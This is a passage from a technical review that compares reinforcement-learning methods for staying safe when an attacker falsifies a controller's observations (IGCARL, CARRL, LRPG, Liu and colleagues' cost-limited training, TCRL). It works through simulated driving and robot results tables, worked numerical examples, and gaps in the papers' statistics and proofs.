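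If the actions are scaled, the threshold allows a steady error that puts the car more than its own length out of place within four seconds. The threshold may still help, since it rules out larger errors at every step. But it can't guarantee a safe turn, because an attacker that plans ahead can cause permitted errors in the same direction each time.

The size of the attack is just as hard to interpret. The attacker can change each reading by at most 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, depending on the test. If the readings were in metres, the largest change would be only five centimetres, yet plain SAC failed more than nine times in ten at that size. The readings were therefore probably scaled too.

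### Results for the left turn

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the car completed the turn without a collision, with standard deviations. TD3 is a successor to DDPG that also outputs a single action. "Safety-limited SAC" is SAC with a Lagrangian limit on safety cost, and FNI is a safe-driving method from He's group. Neither has a specific defence against false observations.

| Method | No attack | Attack 0.01 | Attack 0.03 | Attack 0.05 |
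|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 41.3 ± 31.5 | 3.5 ± 0.8 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| SAC | 100 | 99.2 ± 0.5 | 35.4 ± 19.8 | 6.5 ± 7.0 |
| TD3 | 74.4 ± 15.1 | 57.0 ± 22.1 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 5.3 ± 0.6 |
| Safety-limited SAC | 100 | 98.5 ± 0.8 | 16.8 ± 1.3 | 4.8 ± 3.7 |
| FNI | 100 | 90.4 ± 2.5 | 50.3 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 0.5 |
| DARRL | 98.5 ± 3.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 57.3 ± 23.3 | 68.2 ± 2.3 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 ± 4.0 | 74.5 ± 1.3 | 87.2 ± 1.8 |

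IGCARL did best under the two larger attacks. Its success rate was 74.50% at 0.03 and 87.17% at 0.05, compared with 57.25% and 68.17% for DARRL. These are gains of 17.25 and 19 percentage points. Fan and colleagues report the gains as 30.1% and 27.9%, which are relative increases. The gain at 0.05 is more convincing, because the standard deviation of DARRL's results at 0.03 is larger than the gap between the two methods.

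IGCARL has no advantage under the smallest attack. Its score of 96.0% is below DARRL's 97.4% and plain SAC's 99.2%, although the differences are within IGCARL's standard deviation. The paper's headline claim of at least a 27.9% improvement over the best earlier methods excludes this case.

IGCARL's robustness doesn't seem to come from driving slowly. Without an attack, it averaged 12.57 m/s, about 4% less than the fastest method (the paper gives 2.5%), and it was slightly faster under the larger attacks.

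Strangely, the table shows that IGCARL and DARRL both did better at 0.05 than at 0.03. For a fixed policy, the best attack at 0.05 must do at least as much harm as the best attack at 0.03, because the attacker can always use the smaller changes. Most likely, Fan and colleagues trained separate agents for each attack size, and those that faced the stronger attack may have learned a better defence. This would fit the other results, since the five methods that didn't train against an attacker all did much worse at 0.05 than without an attack. Alternatively, the learned attacker may have been further from optimal at 0.05. Testing each trained agent at all three sizes would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

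The averages also suggest that the number of training runs differed between columns. Each test used 200 episodes, so a single run's success rate must be a multiple of 0.5%. The averages without an attack and at 0.01 are all consistent with five runs, those at 0.03 with four, and those at 0.05, such as 68.17 and 87.17, with three. A missing run can't explain IGCARL's improvement at 0.05, because with a standard deviation of 1.3, none of four runs at 0.03 could have been above 77%. But the differing numbers of runs are another reason for caution about small differences between columns.

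Fan and colleagues also tested the agents in two lighter traffic settings, with a vehicle arriving about every 14 or 33 seconds. In the main experiment, a vehicle arrived with probability 0.5 each second, or about every two seconds on average. In the lighter traffic, IGCARL still did about ten percentage points better than DARRL under the largest attack. With a vehicle about every 14 seconds, FNI's success rate fell from around 80% to below 10% as the attack grew stronger. The additional tests didn't cover roads busier than those in training.

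### Testing whether small shifts are enough

The clearest test of the limit on policy shift would be to train IGCARL without it and leave everything else unchanged. Fan and colleagues don't report this experiment. They show one traffic situation in which, without the limit, the attack turns braking at 5 m/s² into acceleration at 6 m/s². With the limit, the car brakes at 6 m/s². This example illustrates what the limit is meant to do, but it can't show how many collisions the limit prevents.

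The comparison with DARRL doesn't isolate the effect of bounding the policy's response to an attack either, because DARRL also bounds it. IGCARL's advantage may come from its planning attacker, its limit on collision risk, or better-chosen settings.

TD3 provides a less direct test. Fan and colleagues took five true observations from an episode and changed each by at most 0.1 in total along two directions, the one that most affects the policy's mean action and another at right angles to it. TD3 seemed the steadiest of the baselines, yet it completed only about 3% of turns under the planned attack at 0.03 and 5% at 0.05. They conclude that local smoothness doesn't guarantee overall robustness.

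That conclusion is sound, but TD3's failure doesn't show that a small shift under the planned attack would fail to protect the car. The planned attack can change all 20 readings by 0.05 each, a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22, which is more than twice the largest change in the smoothness test. TD3's policy could change little near a true observation but sharply a little further away. Fan and colleagues don't report its shift under the planned attack, so it is unclear whether small shifts accumulated or the attack caused large ones. TD3 also failed about a quarter of the turns without any attack, so false readings don't explain all of its failures.

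Fan and colleagues attribute TD3's local steadiness to its deterministic policy. This explanation is incomplete, because the test used the mean action for every method, which also removed the randomness from SAC and PPO. TD3's accelerations may instead have been near the limits of their range, where a network with a bounded output usually responds little to small changes in its input. A larger change could still move the acceleration away from the limit. As with COR-AC's nearly certain policy, a small measured shift would then be weak evidence of how the car behaves when it has to change its action.

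A record of one episode at 0.05 shows more clearly how crashes develop. The policies of plain SAC and safety-limited SAC shifted noticeably in the first ten steps, before the intersection. Those of FNI and DARRL shifted very little then, but all four methods crashed between steps 15 and 17, after several steps of attack. IGCARL's policy hardly changed in the first 14 steps, and it completed the turn with only small shifts afterwards. In this episode, staying steady on the approach wasn't enough to prevent a collision in the intersection. An average over the whole episode could hide the difference between those two stages.

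IGCARL was also the steadiest method in the local tests. Its action changed by at most 0.1 in the smoothness test and 0.15 under random noise, while DARRL's sometimes changed by more than 0.2 under the same noise. These results are consistent with the idea that a smaller shift protects the car. But they don't show how much of the effect comes from the limit and how much from training against the planned attack, which also teaches the car to choose safer actions when its readings are false.

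### Attacks at a few critical moments

IGCARL's attacker can falsify the readings at every step. Wei and colleagues argue in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that real dangers are rarer and more concentrated. Their method, CARRL, trains a car to make a similar left turn against an attacker that can act in at most five steps of an episode. The attacker learns when to act and which acceleration to aim for, and again tries to cause collisions.

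Attacking five steps can be enough to cause a crash. With changes of at most 0.03 per reading, this attacker made PPO crash in 82% of episodes, although PPO never crashed without an attack. A limit on the average policy shift over 30 steps would give each of these five steps a weight of only one thirtieth, even though they determine whether the car gets through safely.

Because the attack is limited, the car has few examples of false readings to learn from. If the attacker uses all five of its allowed steps in a 30-step episode, an ordinary replay buffer will supply about 11 attacked transitions in a batch of 64. CARRL therefore keeps two replay buffers, one for normal transitions and one for attacked transitions, and draws half of each batch from each buffer. Each batch then contains 32 attacked transitions, and the car still practises driving with accurate readings.

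The actor and critic both train on the observation that the car actually received. For attacked transitions this is the false observation, so the car learns what its action led to when it was deceived. A separate limit keeps its response close to the response it would have made to the true observation:

average over attacked transitions of KL(π(·|s)‖π(·|s̃)) ≤ 0.1.

For a Gaussian policy whose standard deviation stays the same, a divergence of 0.1 allows the mean action to move by about 0.45 standard deviations. If CARRL averaged the divergence over the whole batch, half of which is unattacked, the mean action could move by about 0.63 standard deviations on the attacked half.

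A single dual variable enforces this limit. Unlike IGCARL, CARRL doesn't separately limit the collision risk of actions taken on true observations, and relies on the normal replay buffer to preserve ordinary driving. Because CARRL measures the shift with KL divergence, the car can also reduce the measured shift by acting more randomly, which doesn't reduce IGCARL's squared action difference.

Training alternates between the car and the attacker, presumably with one held fixed while the other learns. After the car's policy improves, the attacker can look for weaknesses in it. This is meant to keep the car from learning to defend against only one pattern of attack.

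The table gives CARRL's success rates alongside those of the main baselines, and each method's average speed without an attack.

| Method | No attack | Attack 0.03 | Attack 0.05 | Attack 0.07 | Speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 17.8 ± 0.3 | 12.7 ± 0.6 | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC | 89.2 ± 9.0 | 43.0 ± 3.5 | 12.8 ± 2.4 | 9.2 ± 3.3 | 12.81 |
| Safety-limited SAC | 96.3 ± 6.4 | 68.0 ± 10.3 | 48.2 ± 5.0 | 38.7 ± 0.3 | 12.68 |
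| DARRL | 81.7 ± 7.7 | 48.2 ± 15.0 | 42.2 ± 24.0 | 34.8 ± 14.3 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 100 | 96.3 ± 0.6 | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 61.3 ± 0.3 | 10.98 |

CARRL led safety-limited SAC, the best baseline under attack, by 28, 47 and 23 percentage points. These gains are much larger than IGCARL's over DARRL, but the two sets of results aren't comparable because the attackers differ and Wei and colleagues didn't test IGCARL. Their baselines were also weaker. Without an attack, DARRL succeeded in 81.7% of episodes in their experiments, compared with 98.5% in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

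Some of CARRL's advantage may come from slower driving, which gives a car more time to recover from a bad action. CARRL drove about 15% slower than PPO without an attack, and at a similar speed under attack. Wei and colleagues consider the lower speed a reasonable trade-off for safety, but they don't report a comparison with an ordinary agent trained to drive at the same speed. They also don't report results for CARRL without the limit on policy shift, so the limit's contribution is as uncertain as it is for IGCARL.

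The small standard deviations also need some caution. Wei and colleagues describe five training runs with 500 test episodes each, so every average should be a multiple of 0.04 percentage points. Several published averages, including CARRL's 61.33%, are not. Most would fit three runs of 200 episodes each. The large gaps would probably remain after a correction, but three runs would be weak evidence for the claim that CARRL gives consistent results across training runs.

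CARRL also did best when Wei and colleagues changed the traffic density. They lowered the chance of a new vehicle each second from 0.5 to 0.3 in one test and raised it to 0.7 in another. In the heavier traffic, CARRL's success rate was close to 100% at an attack size of 0.03 and above 50% at 0.07, while most baselines failed almost every time. The IGCARL experiments used lighter traffic, which is a less demanding test.

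Wei and colleagues trained another version of CARRL with an attack at every step, to find out whether training against occasional attacks prepares the car for constant ones. This version did worse than CARRL both on accurate readings and under the five-step attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that it saw too few accurate readings in training to learn ordinary driving. Constant attacks also leave the normal replay buffer empty, so the comparison changes more than the attacker's strategy.

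When both versions faced constant attacks, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83 percentage points lower, but its success rate was also 6.5 points lower. About 33 more episodes in every hundred must therefore have ended without a collision or a completed turn. The car probably ran out of time in those episodes, and neither the attacker's goal nor the collision rate accounts for that outcome.

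## Putting return first and robustness second

The driving methods described so far limit the policy shift, and sometimes the collision risk, then accept whatever return is still attainable. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, reverse this priority. They fix the largest loss of return that the designer will tolerate, then look for the most robust policy within that tolerance. They call their algorithm lexicographically robust policy gradient (LRPG), after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first, just as robustness here matters only among policies whose return is good enough.

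### The same trade-off with the limit on the other side

Write J* for the best expected return on true observations and τ for the tolerated loss. With the policy shift C(π) as the measure of robustness, the reversed problem is

minimise C(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J* − τ.

| | Limit on shift | Limit on lost return |
|---|---|---|
| Designer sets | Largest average shift, ε | Largest loss of return, τ |
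| Solution guarantees | Average shift of at most ε | Return of at least J* − τ on true observations |
| Solution leaves open | How much return the policy gives up | How much shift remains |
| Always meets the limit | A policy that ignores its observations | The ordinary best policy, however fragile |

Neither problem directly guarantees a return under attack.

In the earlier one-variable example, a policy that reacts with strength x has a return of 2x − x² and a shift of x². The best return is 1, at x = 1, and any other strength lowers the return by (1 − x)². With a tolerated loss of 0.25, x must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the shift is smallest at x = 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 on the shift gave the same answer.

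The multiplier now belongs to the limit on return:

L(x, λ_return) = x² + λ_return [(1 − x)² − τ].

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives λ_return = x/(1 − x). This is the reciprocal of the dual variable for the limit on shift, which was (1 − x)/x.

| Tolerated loss τ | Strength x | Shift | λ_return | λ_shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
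| 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 4 |

Giving up the first 1% of the return reduces the shift by 19%, because the return is nearly flat around its peak. A small tolerance can therefore be worthwhile if the return in the real task is similarly flat around its peak.

### Random noise and the return it costs

Jarne Ornia and colleagues model false observations with a noise kernel T, where T(s̃|s) is the probability that the agent observes s̃ when the true state is s. The adversary of Zhang and colleagues is a special case that puts all the probability on one false state. The agent has no access to T and no memory for filtering out the noise.

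Acting on noisy observations gives the agent a new set of action probabilities in each true state:

π_T(a|s) = Σ T(s̃|s) π(a|s̃), summed over s̃.

For example, suppose a car keeps its lane with probability 0.8 when the gap ahead looks long and 0.4 when it looks short. If a long gap looks short 10% of the time, a car facing a long gap keeps its lane with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

The robustness regret is the return a policy loses to noise, J(π) − J(π_T). Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a policy maximally robust if its regret is zero or less. Only a suboptimal policy can gain from noise. A car that always chose the wrong action would do better if noise sometimes made it choose the right one, so it would count as maximally robust. This is one reason to limit the loss of return first.

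Their formal problem is to minimise this regret within the tolerance τ. Because they assume that T is unknown, LRPG minimises a form of policy shift instead. The justification uses four sets of policies, each containing the one before it. The examples below assume noise that confuses medium gaps with long ones but never affects short gaps.

| Set | Effect of the noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant policies | None, because the policy ignores its observations | Always keep the lane |
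| Fixed points | Action probabilities stay the same in every state | Treat medium and long gaps alike, but short ones differently |
| Zero disadvantage | Any change in the probabilities has no effect on expected value | Move left at medium gaps and right at long ones, where both lanes are equally good |
| Maximally robust | The expected return doesn't fall | Lose from some starting states and gain as much from others |

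Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that zero disadvantage is enough for maximal robustness. They suppose that noise affecting only one action causes no loss in any state. If the noise continues, the loss from each state equals the discount factor γ times the average loss from the next state. The largest loss is then at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

The sets of constant policies and fixed points don't depend on the rewards, but the other two sets do. A policy outside the set of fixed points may lose nothing in the current task but become fragile when the rewards change. The paper also claims that a single reward function makes every such policy fragile, but the reward function in the proof depends on the policy. The proof therefore supports only the weaker claim that each such policy has some reward function under which noise harms it.

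### Why ignoring the observation gives zero shift

A constant policy gives action a the same probability v(a) after every observation. Under any noise, its probability of that action is

π_T(a|s) = Σ T(s̃|s) v(a) = v(a),

because the probabilities in T add up to 1 for each true state. An attacker can't change it either, however large the false changes to the readings.

A policy that takes the same action everywhere satisfies any limit on policy shift, so only the return term in the training objective favors using observations. If the critic's estimates are poor, or the dual variable for shift is very large, the return term's effect may be too weak, and training could produce such a constant policy.

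With a threshold of zero, even a correct solution would be a constant policy, the one with the highest return. This policy might do quite well in a task like COR-AC's, where a separate model controls the car's speed and always keeping the lane is a reasonable choice. It would therefore be a useful baseline, because a robust policy that can't beat it has gained no return from using its sensors. The driving comparisons described above don't include it.

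A limit of τ on lost return excludes constant policies whenever using the observations raises return by more than τ. In the one-variable example, the policy that ignores the feature loses a return of 1, so any τ below 1 excludes it.

### Aiming at constant policies on purpose

LRPG is designed to push policies towards constant ones, and relies on the limit on return to stop them before they get there. The designer chooses a training noise T̃ whose only fixed points are constant policies. With a finite number of states, T̃ has this property if a chain of misreadings can lead from any state to any other. In the state where a fixed-point policy is most likely to brake, the braking probability must equal the average over the states that the agent might observe instead. None of those probabilities can be higher, so they must all be the same. Repeating the argument along the chain extends this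 to every state. Bounded uniform noise and Gaussian noise have the corresponding property for continuous observations.

Constant policies are fixed points of every noise kernel, so a policy at distance *a* from the nearest constant policy is within *a* of a fixed point of the true, unknown noise. This bound is not very informative for policies that need their sensors. For example, if a driving policy always brakes at a short gap and never at a long one, every constant policy differs from it by a total variation of at least 0.5 in one of those states.

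The measure that LRPG minimises is

K = ½ Σ d(s) Σ [π(a|s) − π_T̃(a|s)]²,

where the outer sum is over states, the inner sum is over actions, and d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. Because it averages the noisy policy before comparing it with the original, shifts in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a car keeps its lane with probability 0.2 at a gap of 20 metres, 0.5 at 30 and 0.8 at 40. If the noise makes 30 metres look like 20 or 40 equally often, the average stays at 0.5 and that state adds nothing to K. This is reasonable for noise that is random at every step, but an attacker could show 20 metres every time.

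### One update of LRPG

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ranking method, with algorithms that maximise one reward signal and then a second subject to the first. LRPG makes return the first objective and low policy shift the second, and it can extend any policy-gradient algorithm, including actor-critic methods.

At each step, the agent acts on the true observation and draws one false reading from T̃. Until the return has converged, the algorithm records its current value as k, an estimate of the best return. It then updates the policy's parameters:

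θ ← θ + (β₁ + λβ₂) ∇J + β₂ G.

G moves the action probabilities at the true observation towards those at the false one, which it treats as a fixed target. If the policy stores a separate list of probabilities for each state and the step size is 0.1, an update from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) towards (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives (0.78, 0.12, 0.1). Without the return term, repeating this update would average out the differences between states until the action probabilities were the same in every state.

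The multiplier enforces the order of the objectives:

λ ← [λ + η (k − τ − J)]₊.

This is the usual dual update, except that the constraint requires a return of at least k − τ, so a higher λ gives more weight to return rather than to keeping the policy shift small.

The step sizes β₁, β₂ and η shrink during training, slowly enough that each one's sum over all steps is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite, as with 1/t. The method is meant to optimise return on a faster time scale than robustness, so β₁ should be larger than β₂. But β₁ keeps pushing the return up even when λ is zero, which can prevent the policy from using its full tolerance.

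In the one-variable example, the update stops at x = (r + λ)/(1 + r + λ), where r = β₁/β₂. With r = 3, λ is 0 and the update stops at x = 0.75. The policy has given up only 0.0625 of the permitted 0.25, and its shift is 0.5625 instead of 0.25. As r grows without limit, x approaches 1, where the policy gains no robustness. The update can reach x = 0.5 only if r is at most 1, in which case λ = 1 − r.

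### The convergence claim and its assumptions

According to the paper's main theorem, LRPG converges with probability 1 to a policy with the smallest shift among those whose return is within the tolerance. If the underlying algorithm finds only a local optimum, this result applies only near that optimum, and the tolerance is measured from the optimum's return.

The theorem requires the underlying algorithm to converge when it maximises return alone. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other under any policy. A lane-changing car doesn't meet this second requirement, because a policy that always keeps its lane never reaches the other lanes.

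The proof for the robustness step covers policies that store a separate list of probabilities for each state. Neural networks share parameters between states, and G isn't the exact gradient of K, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer only an argument that the approximation should work for networks.

The proof also seems to have a gap where it combines the two objectives. It assumes that if every stationary point of each objective is an optimum, the same holds for any weighted sum of them, which is false in general. For example, two smooth hills with peaks far apart have one stationary point each, but their sum has two peaks with a low point between them. The theorem also omits a condition on β₁/β₂, without which the one-variable example can fail.

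### Results in small grid worlds

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested LRPG on three tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing, the agent has to get past dangerous cells, and in DynamicObstacles it has to avoid moving objects. A single wrong action often ends the episode with no reward or a negative one.

The researchers trained LRPG with either uniform or Gaussian noise, and compared its PPO version with ordinary PPO and the penalised PPO of Zhang and colleagues. For each algorithm, the researchers trained ten agents and reported the median agent's reward over 50 episodes. The last row of each group shows results under deliberate attacks, and the two rows above it show results under random noise.

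| Task and test | PPO | LRPG, uniform | LRPG, Gaussian | Penalised PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LavaGap** | | | | |
| No noise | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Uniform noise | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Attack | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| **LavaCrossing** | | | | |
| No noise | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
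| Gaussian noise | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Attack | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| **DynamicObstacles** | | | | |
| No noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Uniform noise | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Attack | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

LRPG did better than the penalty under random noise in every task, and it reduced return very little when there was no noise. Under attack, the penalty did better in all three tasks, although its lead in DynamicObstacles was small compared with the variation in the results. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the two methods as similarly robust, which obscures this pattern. Each method did best against the kind of disturbance it had trained on, since LRPG trains on random noise and Zhang and colleagues' penalty uses the worst false reading that its search can find. LRPG may also have been more exposed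 to attack because opposite shifts cancel in K.

The results were weaker with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older and simpler method than PPO. LRPG still helped against random noise, but often not against attacks. In LavaCrossing, the attack reduced ordinary A2C to 0.06, and LRPG scored 0.04 with uniform training noise and 0.01 with Gaussian. In DynamicObstacles, ordinary A2C scored −0.54 under attack, and LRPG scored −0.53 with Gaussian noise and −0.21 with uniform. The gain was large only in LavaGap, where LRPG with uniform noise raised the score from 0.27 to 0.79.

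A variant for A2C minimised the disadvantage, which is the value lost to noise, instead of the shift in the policy. In DynamicObstacles under uniform noise, its reward was 0.56, compared with at most 0.45 for the other two versions and 0.27 for ordinary A2C. Under attack, it scored −0.51. This variant lets the policy shift between equally good actions, but it depends on accurate value estimates, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

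It is unclear how much return the agents could give up. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report a tolerance of 0.99k, chosen to stay as close as possible to the best return. In their update, this would put the floor at 1% of the best return, but they probably meant 99%. The high rewards without noise don't show which floor they used, because β₁ would have supported the return even if the floor had been too low to matter.

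### Later work on ranked objectives

More recent research has developed the ranking method. *LPPG-RL* (2025) handles the order of objectives by projecting policy gradients, and it works with continuous spaces and standard algorithms such as PPO and SAC. Its experiments compare it with baselines including the lexicographic PPO of Skalse and colleagues on a two-dimensional navigation task. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* proves bounds on how far its algorithm falls short of the best possible strategy. Both papers study ranked objectives in general, so they don't show whether LRPG's weakness under attack would persist with a better optimiser.

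*LiRA* (2024) applies a similar idea to a broader range of disturbances. The designer specifies how conservative the controller may be, and training adjusts the adversary's strength accordingly. Unlike a fixed attack limit δ, this keeps the adversary weaker while the agent performs poorly and makes it stronger as the agent learns.

### Choosing which quantity to limit

Maximizing return under a limit on shift selects the same policy as minimizing shift under a floor on return when both use the same measure of shift and any tighter limit would lower the highest achievable return. Suppose a policy has the highest return among those with a shift of at most ε. Under these conditions, no policy with a smaller shift can match its return, so minimizing shift with the floor set at that return selects the same policy.

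The two forms can differ when policies tie. If two policies have the same return and both meet a loose threshold on shift, the first form ranks them equally, whereas the reversed form ranks the steadier one higher, even at τ = 0. If the tolerance is large enough to allow constant policies, the reversed form ranks those equally, although always keeping the lane may be much better than always moving left. The first form would rank the better one higher.

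They also respond differently if the attack is stronger than expected. Suppose the attacker in the one-variable example can falsify the feature by twice as much, so that the shift becomes 4x². Retraining with the shift limited to 0.25 gives x = 0.25 and a return of about 0.44. Retraining with the loss limited to 0.25 keeps x at 0.5 and the return at 0.75, but the shift rises to 1.

A limit on lost return suits a designer who knows what performance the task requires but not what noise to expect. However, it needs a good estimate of the best return. If the estimate is too high, no policy may reach the floor and λ will keep rising, which leaves robustness with almost no influence. A limit on shift needs no such estimate and is the better choice when the designer must show that a specified attack can't move the policy far on average.

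For driving, a limit on lost return is only as good as the reward function. COR-AC's average return is about 121, so a 1% tolerance would allow a loss of 1.2, equal to the direct penalty for twelve collisions.

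## Methods that target harm or attacked return instead

If a reward function treats a collision as a minor loss, an unsafe policy can still earn a high return. A designer could use a separate cost signal for harm and limit the cost that an agent incurs while its observations are false, instead of bounding how far the policy shifts. The designer could then ignore changes in action that do no harm.

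Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated robots in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They first attacked agents that had a cost limit but no defence against false observations.

### Attacks that raise the reward

In one task used by Liu and colleagues, a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit or crosses a boundary. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the cost limit. Every tempting policy must exceed the cost limit, because no policy within it can earn more than the best one.

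An attacker can therefore cause harm by increasing the robot's reward. If the false readings understate the robot's speed, it runs faster and exceeds the speed limit, but its reward also rises, so an operator who monitors only the reward would see nothing wrong.

The best policy also has no margin for error. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 5, a safe policy has a cost of 3 and a tempting one a cost of 23. A robot that picks the tempting policy in one episode out of ten has an average cost of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5. This is still within the limit, and it earns more than the safe policy alone. If the robot may choose at random in this way, its best policy uses the whole allowance, and any attack that adds cost breaks the limit. (The trained robots were more cautious than this. Their average costs on true observations ranged from 0 to 4.6, with a limit of 5.)

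Liu and colleagues built two attacks on this basis. In the true state s, the maximum-cost attack searches for the false observation s̃ that maximises

the average of Q_cost(s, a), with a drawn from π(·|s̃),

where Q_cost is a critic that estimates future cost. The maximum-reward attack does the same with a critic for reward.

For a car in the running task, the average cost was 0.16 without an attack. Either attack raised it to 184 in a 200-step episode, while the reward rose from 561 to 625.

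Searching for the largest policy shift caused harm less reliably. In a task where a car must circle inside a safe zone, this attack produced a cost of 4.9, compared with 29.6 for random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that lowering a robot's reward can keep it away from risky places. When a drone did the circling task, however, the largest-shift attack produced a cost of 42, compared with 24 for the maximum-cost attack and 20 for the maximum-reward attack.

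An attack designed to minimise reward lowered the running car's reward from 561 to 497 but left its cost at zero. So even if an agent keeps most of its return under this kind of attack, a different attack could still easily make it exceed a safety limit.

### A cost limit that applies under attack

Write π∘ν for the policy π acting on observations that the attack ν has falsified. The training problem is

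maximise J(π∘ν) subject to J_cost(π∘ν) ≤ ε_cost for every permitted attack ν,

where J_cost is the expected discounted cost. The Lagrangian for a given attack is

J(π∘ν) − λ [J_cost(π∘ν) − ε_cost].

The dual variable λ now weights harm instead of policy shift. The robot acts on false readings while it collects experience, so it learns what happens as a result. The attack starts small and grows during training, because a strong attack early on can stop the robot from exploring.

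In theory, it is enough to train against the attack that causes the highest possible cost, because a policy that stays within the limit under that attack stays within it under every other permitted attack. But the gradient search may not find that attack. For an undefended four-legged robot in the running task, the maximum-cost attack produced a cost of 66, while the maximum-reward attack produced a cost of 121.

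One reason may be that the critic's published update draws the next action from the policy at the true next state. Its estimate therefore assumes a single false reading followed by normal behaviour, so an attacker that relies on this estimate doesn't plan for the false readings it will supply later.

### Comparison with a fixed penalty on shift

Liu and colleagues compared their method with a version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The penalised agents trained on true observations with the same cost limit, plus a fixed-weight KL penalty on how far the policy shifted in response to the false observation that changed it most.

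Each cell below gives the average reward without an attack, then the highest average cost under any of five attacks. The attacks are random noise, the largest-shift attack, a version of the largest-shift attack that is used only in risky states, the maximum-cost attack, and the maximum-reward attack.

| Task | No defence | KL penalty | Trained under maximum-cost attack | Trained under maximum-reward attack |
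|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 / 184 | 534 / 13.8 | 506 / 0.02 | 498 / 0.04 |
| Drone, running | 346 / 79 | 339 / 56.9 | 263 / 13.5 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 703 / 121 | 700 / 123 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 447 / 89 | 436 / 126 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone, circling | 707 / 42 | 600 / 72.8 | 310 / 11.2 | 358 / 12.3 |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 187 / 81 | 198 / 82 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

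Training under attack reduced the cost far more than the penalty did. When the circling car faced only the maximum-cost attack, its average cost was 126.3 with the penalty and 1.44 with training under that attack. The penalty didn't help in four of the six tasks. It may have made matters worse for the circling car by keeping it competent enough to drive in too wide a circle. Under the maximum-reward attack, the undefended car's reward fell to 296, whereas the penalised car's rose to 469.

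Without an attack, the safer agents earned between 10% and 56% less reward than the undefended agents, while the penalised agents never earned more than 15% less. The two methods therefore traded off reward and safety very differently. A heavier penalty might have lowered both the reward and the cost, but Liu and colleagues don't report results for different weights. Their results show that this penalty was inadequate but don't rule out other limits on shift.

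The loss of reward may also depend on the learning algorithm. With FOCOPS, another method for learning under a cost limit, the circling car earned 304 without a defence and 306 after training under the maximum-reward attack. Its cost under that attack fell from 48.9 to 0.8. However, the undefended FOCOPS car had less reward to lose than the undefended car in the table, which earned 447.

Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the KL penalty but using their own attacks to choose the false readings. This worked well for the running car, which earned a reward of 552 without an attack, more than either version trained under attack, and had a cost of at most 3.3 under attack. In other tasks it prevented learning. With the maximum-reward attack, the running drone and the circling four-legged robot earned less than 1.

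These failures occur because the penalty treats the policy's action at the true state as correct and trains the policy to act the same way on the attacked observation. Suppose a robot is running at the speed limit and the attack shows it a lower speed, at which its policy would accelerate. The penalty trains it not to accelerate at the lower speed either. If this happens at every speed, the robot can end up standing still. Its policy then shifts little under attack and it never breaks the speed limit, but it doesn't do the task.

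### Attacks that build up over time

Liu and colleagues let the attacker choose each false reading independently. Xu and colleagues argue that some real disturbances develop gradually, such as a laser that shines ever more brightly into a car's camera until the car steers into the oncoming lane. Their method, TCRL, adds a limit on how quickly the false change may vary. If pₜ is the change to the observation at step t, then

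‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ bₜ, with bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖.

The bound bₜ keeps growing while the attack continues, so it eventually has no effect. Suppose no reading may change by more than 0.05, α is 0.1 and b starts at 0.01. A full-sized attack adds 0.005 to b at each step, so b reaches 0.1 after 18 steps. Two changes of at most 0.05 can't differ by more than 0.1, so from then on the attacker can choose any change within the 0.05 limit. Even before that, the rule only removes options, so an ideal attacker without it could do at least as much damage.

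TCRL estimates the worst future cost without training an attacker. Convex relaxation, the bounding method that Zhang and colleagues used for their penalty, gives a range Ω(s′) that contains every action the policy could take if an attacker falsified the next state s′. The critic's target is then

c + γ × max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q_cost(s′, a′).

This estimate ignores the rule on gradual change, so it should also cover attackers that choose each reading independently.

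The definition of the estimate uses a maximum, but the published training loss and the proof use a minimum. A critic trained with the minimum would estimate the least harm an attacker could do. For example, if the current cost is 0, γ is 0.99 and the possible actions lead to future costs of 2, 5 and 10, the maximum gives a target of 9.9 and the minimum gives 1.98. A minimum is correct when the critic estimates reward, so the formula may be left over from a method that does so.

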